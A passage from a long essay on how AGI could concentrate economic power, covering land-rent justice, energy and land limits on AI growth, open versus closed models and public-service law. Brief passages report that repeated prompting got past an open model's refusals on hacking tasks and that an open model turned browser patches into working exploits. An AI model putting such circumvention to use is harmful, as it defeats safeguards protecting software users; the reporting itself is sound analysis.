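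The wheat example shows how far apart these views are. After the machines arrive, one landlord collects 5,000 sacks a year in rent, while each of 100 landless workers earns half a sack and needs 3 to survive. What the landlord owes under Nozick's test depends on how much the workers could have grown if the land had stayed open to all. That might be 10 sacks each, as before, or perhaps only 3, because people plant less where anyone can take the harvest. The table's calculation for Paine uses a land value of 20 times the yearly rent, an owner's death every 30 years on average, and an even split of the money among all the workers.

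| Principle | Sacks due to each worker per year | Share of the landlord's rent |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick, if open land would yield 3 sacks per person | 2.5 | 5% |
| Paine | 3.3 | 6.7% |
| Nozick, if open land would yield 10 sacks per person | 9.5 | 19% |
| George | 50 | 100% |

Any of these amounts, added to the workers' wage of half a sack, would keep them alive, though the lowest would leave them with exactly 3 sacks. Under George's tax, each worker would have 50.5 sacks, the same as one who owned an acre outright. The views differ greatly on fairness but much less on whether the landlord may let people starve.

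George's tax would also raise more money when people needed it more. The fund would grow with rents if AI owners bid up the price of land, and if they didn't, it would stay small but people could afford land anyway. The tax would do nothing about a withheld service, however, because George believed people owned what they made and would have left robots and software untaxed. It would also miss most income if, as Growiec and colleagues expect, most income went to the owners of computing hardware.

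### A libertarian reply

Many libertarians deny that the first owner of a piece of land took anything from anyone. Murray Rothbard held that humanity has no prior claim on unowned land, so the first user owes no rent. On his view, the owner of the last waterhole could charge any price for its water.

David Schmidtz gives a more moderate reply in *The Institution of Property* (1994). He argues that leaving land in common may leave latecomers with less, because people overgraze open land and nobody improves it. Philosophers tend to overlook this when they picture the first owners as winners who left less for everyone after them. The first settlers lived miserably, and people born centuries later live far better without owning any of the original claims, because property made their bread, tools and medicine possible. Schmidtz concludes that Locke's proviso may require people to take land into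 private ownership.

George's plan also raises a problem of fairness to buyers. Someone who saved for years and paid 1,000 sacks for an acre that earns 50 a year would lose nearly all of that if the government taxed away the rent. She didn't take the acre from the commons, and the seller would keep her payment.

Schmidtz is persuasive about the past, but latecomers did well largely because owners needed workers and paid them, and because mass production made goods cheap. AGI would make goods cheaper still but end the need for workers. His argument would still hold if cheap goods made up for lost wages. But if rents rose faster than people's incomes, latecomers would be worse off than on open land, and by his own reasoning the owners would bear some responsibility for that. Only a view like Rothbard's avoids this conclusion, because it accepts that the owner of the last waterhole may let people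 die of thirst.

### What owners owe and what they would do

In 1987 the drug company Merck promised to give away ivermectin, which prevents river blindness, to anyone who needed it for as long as they needed it. The patients were too poor to pay. Merck owed them nothing by Nozick's reasoning, but it has since donated billions of treatments.

The promoters of the Otmoor enclosure owed the cottagers something even by Nozick's low standard, because the cottagers were worse off without the common, but some of them ended up with only £5.

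One reason for the difference is how much the owners had to give up. Merck's pills were cheap to make, and people who couldn't pay for them were not going to become customers, whereas landowners could not have any land that was left to the Otmoor cottagers. Similarly, letting a town use medical software would cost an AI owner almost nothing once the software exists, so even a slight charitable impulse might be enough. Letting the town keep 1,000 acres and a river would cost the owner whatever machines could have earned with them, and that amount may rise as the economy grows. Owners are therefore likely to be more generous with the services they create, which Nozick thinks they don't owe to anyone, than with land and water, where the moral claims against them are strongest.

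## How soon land and energy could run short

AI owners currently give up little by leaving other people their land and energy, because machines need very little of either. In 2025, all the world's data centers, including the many not used for AI, used about 0.3% as much energy as people got from all sources. People disagree about how fast AI's energy use will grow. If it doubled every year, it would match the world's present energy use in about nine years, but at the growth rate official forecasters expect for data centers, it would take more than 40.

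### What people and machines use now

A human body runs on about 100 watts of food energy, so the world's 8.2 billion people need about 0.8 terawatts (trillion watts). The table shows other quantities on the same scale, averaged over day and night throughout the year.

| | Average power in terawatts |
|---|---|
| Data centers, 2025 | 0.055 |
| Solar electricity, 2025 | 0.31 |
| Food for everyone | 0.8 |
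| World energy supply, 2025 | 19 |
| Sunlight that reaches land | about 27,000 |

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules that year, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. The solar figure is the 240 gigawatts given in Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* plus the 30% growth that the Energy Institute found for 2025.

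Farms occupy about 4.8 billion of the world's 14.9 billion hectares of land, and a third of that farmland is cropland. Food takes so much land because crops store well under 1% of the sunlight that falls on them. Machines need far less land. The IEA expects data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, which US solar plants of the kind described earlier could supply from about a million hectares, or one hectare for every 1,600 of cropland.

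### Effects on bills, land and water so far

The IEA calls the 2026 energy shock the largest in history, but its cause is the Hormuz crisis in the Middle East, not AI (Evans 2026, *IEA*). Data centers used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. But they are clustered, so some places can run short while the United States as a whole does not. Of 99 large AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, 15 are in Texas and seven each are in Ohio and Virginia.

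A new data center can raise or lower its neighbors' electricity bills. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to run, nearly all of it for plants and wires that already exist, and sells a billion kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. If a data center buys another 250 million from spare capacity, the average price falls to about 8 cents. If serving it requires $50 million a year of new plants and lines, and all customers share the cost, the price rises to 12 cents.

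Both effects seem to have occurred. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found US states where electricity demand grew more tended to have lower electricity prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have some of the highest concentrations of data centers, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. This doesn't prove that data centers lower prices, since companies may pick states with cheap power and spare capacity.

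More recent figures look worse. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centers. By that estimate, prices would have risen at least 57% without them. Some observers blame the regional grid operator's demand forecasts more than the demand itself. They note that prices in Texas, which also has many data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices, rose only about as much as they did nationally.

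There is less evidence on land, and the high prices paid in Loudoun County and Indiana have not spread to farmland in general. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Data Drain* (2025) describes communities that attract data centers with tax breaks and then find they are unprepared for the amount of land, water and power the centers need.

Data centers' water use is also small nationally but can matter locally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water for cooling in 2023. American farmers use several times that much for irrigation every day. But on a hot day the data center in Lowell uses 118,000 gallons, about as much as 1,400 Americans use at home. Residents of the imaginary town of 10,000 would notice that much extra use in a dry summer.

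### When growth would use up the slack

If energy use grows by the same percentage every year, the time it takes to reach some target is

years = ln(target / start) / ln(1 + growth rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose AI starts at 50 gigawatts. The world's 19 terawatts are 380 times as much. At 30% growth, that gives ln(380) / ln(1.3), which is 5.94 / 0.262, or about 23 years.

The table also estimates when solar power for AI would cover a tenth of all land, which is almost as much as the world's cropland. The date depends on how closely the panels are spaced. At the US plants' output per unit of area, with gaps between rows of panels, that much land would supply about 165 terawatts. Panels laid edge to edge that convert 22% of the sunlight would supply about 600 terawatts.

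| Target | 14% growth a year | 30% growth a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy of all people (0.8 terawatts) | 21 years | 11 years | 4 years |
| World energy supply (19) | 44 | 23 | 9 |
| A tenth of land, with gaps (165) | 60 | 31 | 12 |
| A tenth of land, no gaps (600) | 70 | 36 | 14 |

The starting level of power use makes little difference to the timing. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Starting from 30 gigawatts instead of 50 would add two years if power use grew 30% a year, and nine months if it doubled every year.

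The growth rate matters much more, and forecasters disagree about it partly because they count different things. The 14% is the annual growth implied by the IEA's forecast for all data centers from 2025 to 2030. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives a slightly lower rate, 12% a year, for the five years to 2024. Both averages include older kinds of data center, which are growing more slowly. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed by data centers and the power needed to train a leading model have each roughly doubled every year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power for a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

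AI would arguably catch up with the world's energy use sooner than the table shows, because AI runs on electricity while most of the 19 terawatts is fuel. About two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost when people burn them, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. Excluding that waste, the world uses about 8 terawatts, which AI would match three years earlier at 30% growth.

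The first tenth of all land used for solar power also need not be farmland. About a third of all land is desert, and a solar company has good reason to prefer cheap, sunny ground. But after that first tenth, solar power would fill the rest of the deserts in less than five years if it grew 30% a year, and in less than two if it doubled every year.

### What could slow the growth first

These sums assume that the growth rate lasts. It may not, because several things are already in short supply. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips together, with delays measured in years. The agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. It thinks these bottlenecks make much faster growth before 2030 less likely, but that growth could be faster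 afterwards.

A shortage of chips limits how much energy AI can use, which protects other buyers, as Noah Smith argues. But AI owners can afford to remove many of the obstacles to using more. Ostrovsky notes that power costs little compared with the hardware it runs, so companies that can pay for chips can usually pay for electricity. Rather than wait for the grid, the AI company xAI brought in gas turbines and had a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days. But IEA satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of similar gas projects in the US have begun clearing land or building.

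Permit requirements can stop a project no matter how much money its owner has, and voters have recently used them this way. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), the researcher Carl Shulman doubts that they could hold back growth worldwide. If one country refused to let robots build and another could multiply its income a hundredfold by allowing it, he expects the second would allow it and the first would come under pressure to follow. That is plausible for the world as a whole, but a permit requirement could still protect a particular town, because the machines would go elsewhere.

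Minerals might run short before land does. Solar plants use roughly three tons of copper per megawatt of peak capacity, so covering a tenth of the world's land with them would take about 2 billion tons, twice the known reserves. Companies would look for more copper and use aluminum in much of the wiring, as they already do when copper is expensive. The supply of some other minerals depends on a few producers, notably China, and governments have already restricted trade in them.

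Making solar panels takes energy, which limits how fast solar power can grow. A panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. If solar output doubled every year, making new panels would use about 70% of the electricity from existing ones, compared with about a quarter if output grew 30% a year. Better manufacturing could shorten this time, but doubling every year for 14 years looks much less likely than growing 30% a year for a decade or two.

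Water shortages should be a local problem more than a lasting global one, because people with enough energy can desalinate seawater. Desalinating the 82 gallons an American uses at home each day takes about one kilowatt-hour of electricity, which costs 6 cents at the solar price used earlier. A coastal town with a desalination plant could afford that even on $1,000 per person a year. An inland town would also need a pipeline, and irrigating crops takes far too much water for desalination to be cheap.

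The last limit is heat, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Solar panels add little, since the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight, but nuclear or fusion plants release energy that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel. About 1,500 terawatts from such plants would heat the Earth as strongly as human changes to the atmosphere do now. AI would reach that level in 39 years if its energy use grew 30% a year, or in 15 if it doubled every year.

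### How much work sunlight could power

Shulman has estimated how much machine thinking the Earth could support. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, some 10,000 times what people use. If machines captured 5% of it, they would have over a million watts for every person alive. If computers became as efficient as the human brain, which runs on 20 watts, each person's share could power the equivalent of 50,000 brains, or 10,000 robots that each used as much energy as a human body.

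Working around the clock at $100 an hour, which millions of Americans earn, each of these machine workers would bring in nearly $1 million a year. Shulman puts the total at about $50 billion a year per person. He means this as a measure of how much work the machines could do, valued at today's prices. With 400 trillion of them available, an hour of their work would sell for far less than $100.

Two of his assumptions are demanding. Capturing 5% means 10,000 terawatts, but panels with 22% efficiency would yield only about 6,000 if they covered all the land on Earth. The rest would have to come from the oceans or from better panels. Today's computers are also far less efficient than brains. Shulman compares a brain to one Nvidia H100 chip, which draws 700 watts. With Epoch AI's allowance for cooling and other equipment, a million watts per person would run about 570 of these chips, which by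 his comparison would still give each person the equivalent of 570 workers.

How this affects the price of sunlight depends, as in the hectare example, on how cheap chips and panels become. That example's ceiling of $970,000 a year assumed that a machine worker drew a kilowatt. If it drew 20 watts and its work still sold for a dollar an hour, the ceiling would be 50 times higher.

Comparing people with machines directly avoids guessing that price. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar plants on that much land would produce 22 kilowatts, enough for about 1,100 machine workers as energy-efficient as brains. So if sunlight were the only scarce input, someone who had to rent the land that feeds her would bid against whoever could use it to power 1,100 workers, each at least as productive as she is.

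Yet food would take only a tiny part of an equal share of the Earth's sunlight. If chemists learned to make food from electricity, even wasting four-fifths of the energy, a person would need 500 watts, or one two-thousandth of the million watts in Shulman's estimate. She still couldn't earn those 500 watts by working, because they would power 25 machine workers, so she could be rich or starve depending on whether she owned any of the sunlight.

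### Could supply grow as fast as demand?

People who expect AGI to prevent shortages point out that it could expand supply as well as demand. Their best example is food. *Radical Energy Abundance*, an essay by the head of a company that makes natural gas from sunlight and air, suggests that by 2050 solar panels and chemistry might make most of our food on 0.1% of the land. That may be somewhat optimistic. With the 20% efficiency assumed above, solar farms with normal spacing could feed everyone from about 0.25% of the world's land, compared with the third that agriculture takes up now. Better crops could also help, but by less, because even at their peak the most productive plants capture only a few percent of the sunlight.

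If solar power kept growing at 30% a year and AI's energy use grew at the same rate, AI would never need more than about a sixth of all solar output. If AI's use doubled every year instead, it would pass total solar output in a little over four years.

Fusion would need hardly any land, but it would add to the problem of waste heat on Earth. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity to shed heat. Machines in orbit could use these resources without taking up farmland.

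New places to build can help people who need land even before anyone runs short, because they limit what landowners can charge. In the hectare example, a solar plant's costs other than land came to about $59,000 a year. If those costs were 20% higher at sea, a developer would pay at most about $12,000 a year for the hectare, which is still 30 times what a farmer pays. That limit would fall as building at sea got cheaper, and once robots could build there at almost no extra cost, developers would have little reason to bid for farmland.

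The usual reply is that growing demand would use up the new supply. Doubling the supply of anything delays a shortage by 2.6 years if demand grows 30% a year, and by one year if demand doubles annually. Even the 2-billion-fold increase from space would last only 82 years at 30% growth and 31 years at annual doubling. Epoch AI's essay on subsistence wages treats land and energy as inputs that investment cannot expand. Investment can expand the energy supply while there is still unused sunlight, but eventually the essay's assumption would hold for energy too.

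Greater efficiency may not hold energy demand down either, because so far it has led people to use much more AI. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025. If both figures are right, those data centers did the equivalent of about 15 times as much work as the year before.

There has to be demand for all that work, though, and the IEA expects AI's effect on the wider economy to be modest. It estimates that extra growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% by 2035, because most of that growth would be in office work and other services that use little energy. The estimate is reasonable for AI as a tool, but it is of little use for predicting demand from robots that build mines, factories and more robots, which would use energy much as today's heavy industry does.

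### Who would own the new supply

A farmer who leases land for a solar plant gets the rent, but most of the plant's income goes to whoever paid for the panels. New energy supply built by robots would therefore belong mainly to the robots' owners, unless a government decided otherwise. It would still lower prices for everyone else if it grew faster than the machines' energy use.

In Growiec and colleagues' model, hardware owners end up with nearly all income, but the model leaves out land and energy. If the supply of either grew more slowly than the number of robots, it would be the scarcer input, and its owners would collect the income instead. Shulman also thinks factories and other old assets could lose value relative to natural resources.

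Countries would start with very unequal amounts of land per person. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometer and Australia about three, so Australia has more than a thousand times as much land per person. Shulman answers that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, outside any state's territory. That is true of territory in the strict sense, but coastal states also control the resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, which leaves a little under half of the Earth's surface unclaimed.

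Shulman suggests that if heat were the final limit, governments could share out the right to emit it, as some have done with carbon dioxide. If they capped heat at 1,500 terawatts and gave everyone an equal quota, each person would hold about 180 kilowatts, and the town of 10,000 would hold 1.8 gigawatts, slightly more than Seattle's peak demand. The residents could live very well by keeping a small part of their quota and renting the rest to AI owners. He also mentions prior economic contribution as a possible basis for the quotas, which would leave the town with almost nothing.

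Governments could divide the high seas, the planets and the right to warm the Earth equally without taking anything from anyone, because nobody has paid for them yet. Buyers of farmland, by contrast, could fairly complain if Henry George's tax took away the rent they had paid for. Equal division will be harder once companies have built projects that depend on these resources.

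## Whether any service would be irreplaceable

A town with its own land, water and solar panels would still need things from outside, such as medicines, software and a way to pay strangers. A supplier has lasting power over the town only if nobody else can provide something similar. At present the best AI models don't give their owners that kind of power, because models that anyone can download catch up within months. That is soon enough for most purposes, but often too late for defending computers against attack. The downloadable models also depend on chips that a few companies and governments control.

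### What makes a service hard to replace

A service is hard to replace if it has no close substitute, outsiders can't copy the knowledge behind it, a rival supplier would be expensive to start, and users can no longer manage without it. The lack of a substitute gives the owner power now. Secrecy and start-up costs determine how long that power lasts, and dependence determines how much harm a refusal does. People with type 1 diabetes die without insulin, but several companies make it by well-known methods, so if one refused to supply a town, the town could buy from another.

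| Service | Substitute in 2026 | Can others copy it? | Cost of a rival | Managing without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best AI models | Open models some months behind | Partly | Billions of dollars | Still possible for most people |
| AI-designed medicines | Sometimes an older drug | Often, but patents forbid it | Years of clinical trials | Impossible for some patients |
| Cyber defense | Older tools, which new attacks may beat | Partly | As for the best AI | Only by going offline |
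| Payments | Cash or another network | The software, but not the membership | Low, except for getting people to join | Possible while shops take cash |
| Satellite links | Cables and cell towers in most places | In principle | Billions of dollars | Hard at sea or in a war |

A town could easily keep its own accounts for trade between residents, but it could pay an outside insulin maker only in a form the maker accepts. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad. They kept working inside Russia because the government had set up its own domestic payment system after earlier sanctions.

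Ukraine had no such backup for its satellite links, so it had no alternative when Elon Musk refused its request in 2022 to turn on SpaceX's Starlink service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. His reason wasn't commercial; he later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war.

The law is usually the main obstacle to copying a new medicine. A patent has to describe the drug, so a competent chemist can often make it, but the patent forbids that for about 20 years from filing. Nozick's drug inventor may refuse to sell, but he can't stop others from inventing a different drug for the same disease. AI may make such alternatives much quicker to design. Each would still need clinical trials, which would take too long for a patient who is dying this year.

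### How far behind the open models are

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. I trust the private tests more because developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident.

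The gap doesn't shrink steadily either. It briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These measurements also count from a closed model's release, so they leave out the time its developer had it before then. If a developer keeps a model to itself for three months, and open models match it eight months after its release, the public is 11 months behind the developer.

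Even so, people can do real work with open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualized revenue past $65 billion. Smaller open models run on a home graphics card, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best of these trailed the frontier by a year or less.

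For a town with $1,000 per resident, the price matters as much as the date. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Suppose a year of medical advice from today's best model would cost the town $1 million. At the average rate of decline, a year of equally good advice would cost about $77,000 one year from now and $6,000 two years from now.

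The price of a new capability falls about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge extra for a capability nobody else offers, until competitors arrive. If so, owners quickly lose their power over any one capability.

A reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money, so technology may explain only part of the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and finds that running the newest models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The town might then be able to afford last year's AI but not this year's.

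Closed models are getting cheaper too, which is one reason Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten them less than it appears. Lower prices for closed models help the town as long as both kinds are available. But if open developers lose their customers and stop publishing, the town will get no new models that it can keep regardless of what the supplier decides.

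### When a few months matter

Most illnesses don't adapt to treatment, so old medical software keeps working. Suppose the best model diagnoses 90% of serious cases correctly and improves by one percentage point every four months. A town eight months behind gets 88%. If it has 1,000 serious cases a year, its model makes 20 more wrong diagnoses a year than the best model would make. Those errors do real harm, but the town's care still improves every year, and its residents are much better off than they would be with neither AI nor doctors.

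Attackers adapt, and if they have a newer model than the town, they can find flaws that its tools miss. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

The town doesn't necessarily need the model that finds such flaws, because whoever maintains the software can fix it for everyone. But attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM 5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A town that installs updates a month late is exposed for at least that month. If its waterworks runs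 on custom software, perhaps nobody else will ever look for the flaws.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the time open models take to catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Organizations with access to the best closed models can use those months to repair their systems. A town with only open models doesn't get that time, because attackers can download the same model on the same day.

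### Who has cut off access, and why

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that look after important software. Anthropic said it limited access because the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it needed better safeguards before it could release models like this widely.

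The evidence mostly supports that explanation. AISI, which tests models independently, counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a similar model, Fable 5, to the public. Still, large companies had early access that a small town could not have bought.

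Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company could not easily separate users by nationality on a shared service, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards. But according to the company statement that Willison quotes, the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Both models were still off on June 22 (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026).

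Commercial motives have played a part in other cases. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, with less than a week's notice. News reports said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes coding tools. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. This resembles the refusal to supply a rival that economists predict, though Windsurf could still buy Claude through other companies or use other models.

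OpenAI and Anthropic also try to stop *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, is late with its next large model partly because these defenses have improved, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Blocking distillation protects the American companies' sales as well as any security interest, and it is hard to tell how much each motivates them.

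### Governments as gatekeepers

The United States already restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) works out to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security cites national security and describes the rule as closing a way around existing limits (BIS, 2026).

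Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times. Suppose each new Kimi model is four months behind the best closed model at release. Just before the next release, users would be ten months behind if releases were six months apart, and 16 months behind if they were 12 months apart. The longer wait would affect the town if it relied on Kimi, even though the rule has nothing to do with the town.

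Chinese developers may find ways to limit the damage. Z.AI released a smaller model in November that it says matches others about three or four times its size. Smugglers also get some chips through. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia. US policy has moved in both directions. Baker McKenzie explains that in January 2026 the same bureau had made it easier to export some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200.

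Open models may depend on closed ones more than they seem to. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. If he is right, American companies and officials could slow the development of open models, which are supposed to keep people from depending on them, but they could not take back models people have already downloaded.

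### How people lose the option to go without

Skills can fade even while people are still using them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help with colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before it was introduced. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop.

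A town can also lose its old suppliers without anyone deciding to close them, like the clinic that closed after a company offered free AI diagnosis. Suppose such a clinic costs $2 million a year to run, or $200 per resident. If half the residents switch to the free service, the clinic has to charge the rest $400 each. If nine in ten switch, it has to charge $2,000, which is twice a resident's yearly income in the town example. The clinic then closes, even though each resident who left made a sensible choice.

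The residents could keep the clinic open through a local tax, paid whether or not they use the clinic, to limit what the AI company could later charge. Because the tax would serve as insurance, they might reasonably settle for a smaller clinic that keeps a few doctors in practice and able to teach.

Large companies can avoid dependence more easily. Meta and Microsoft want their employees to stop using Claude, as part of an effort to rely less on other companies' AI (Hale, 2026, *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*). Both have their own models to use instead.

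### Keeping a way back, and the case against open weights

Downloaded weights are the cheapest protection for the town. AISI notes that the original developer can't change or withdraw a model that people run themselves. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Z.AI's latest, takes up about 375 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. It would fit on five H100 chips, which would cost $15 per resident at roughly $30,000 a chip. A model with three trillion parameters would need at least 19 chips, or $57 per resident. Serving many people at once would take more chips, and the town would have to replace them when they wore out.

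That makes public computing capacity a useful addition. A state or a group of towns could own a data center, run open models for residents and keep spare chips. It would also need repair manuals and drug recipes that can be used without AI, and people who practice using them, because a water pump manual is of little use in a town where nobody has ever taken a pump apart.

The objection to open weights is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model either. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor them or ban those who misuse it. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities, because a criminal gang can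 change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, replies that defenders benefit too. His company used an open model to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

Papadatos has the stronger case on the newest hacking abilities, but that case doesn't cover everything the town needs. The town can use a medical model that is a year old. Developers could therefore delay publishing weights until defenders have had time to repair their systems, or publish models with weaker hacking skills. Delay won't make every model safe, because some abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen, might stay dangerous for much longer than a year. A public data center could offer models with those abilities under supervision without releasing the weights, but residents would then depend on whoever ran it.

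## What the law can compel owners to supply or give up

A company that owns the only river near a town can keep residents away from it because police and courts will stop anyone who takes water without permission. A government that enforces this power to exclude can also limit it. Governments already cap what some businesses charge, order others to supply their rivals, and buy land from owners who don't want to sell. But most of these powers either apply only to owners who have chosen to deal with the public or require somebody to pay the owner the market price.

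### Property as power over other people

The law professor Robert Hale (1923) argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* that when a government protects property, it leaves the owner alone but also forces everyone else to keep off, including people who would use no violence. No law forbids eating in general, Hale wrote, but property law forbids a man without money to eat any existing food. To grow his own he would need land, and in a settled country every field also belongs to someone. Unless he owns land or an owner gives him permission, "the law compels him to starve if he has no wages."

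In Hale's time, workers could put pressure on owners by refusing to work, and customers could do so by refusing to buy. Hale added that an employer would feed even workers who lacked this power, as he feeds his horses, to keep them fit for work. People whose labor is worth almost nothing would have neither protection, so much more would depend on what the law lets owners do.

The philosopher Morris Cohen argued in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that if I own what my neighbor needs to live, I can make him do what I want, so power over things is "also imperium over our fellow human beings" (*imperium* was the Roman word for a ruler's authority). Cohen thought the law should therefore give large owners duties as well as rights, as it already did in places. The owner of a New York tenement had to light the halls, keep the roof sound and provide fire escapes, and governments in the First World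 War could insist that landowners farm more intensively.

Neither man wanted to abolish property. Hale said that calling a power coercive did not condemn it, and Cohen thought that some people would always have to hold power over others. *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, a later reply to Cohen, agrees that property is power over people but points out that owners want the state's help against trespassers and want it to hold back in their dealings with neighbors. The argument shows that lawmakers may move the limits of ownership but not where those limits should be, and Cohen admitted that he had no theory for that.

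### Businesses that must serve everyone

In the 1870s, grain from seven or eight western states passed through 14 grain elevators in Chicago on its way east. Nine firms controlled them and agreed on their prices every year. Illinois capped the charge at 2 cents a bushel for the first month of storage. Munn & Scott, which had charged more and had no license, appealed a $100 fine.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Its test was whether the property was "affected with a public interest", meaning that the owner used it in a way that mattered to the community. Similarly, English judges had long said that the owner of the only wharf in a port could charge no more than a reasonable fee.

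*Munn* was about prices, but the same body of old law required innkeepers and carriers to accept all customers, and modern statutes put both duties on electricity and water companies. An AI company that diagnosed everyone in a town whose clinic had closed would fit the test well. A legislature could forbid it to turn patients away and control what it charged. The legislature would not have to prove that medical software belongs to a special class of business, because the Supreme Court largely gave up the test in 1934, when it let New York set the price of milk. Cohen had already called the test a thin excuse, since every large business affects the public.

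*Munn* itself has a weakness, because it lets an owner escape control by "discontinuing the use". Under the old law, a man could also keep a ferry for his own family without any public duty, because only a ferry open to everyone was a public matter. By the same reasoning, an AI owner whose mines and power plants supply only his own data centers might have no public duty either.

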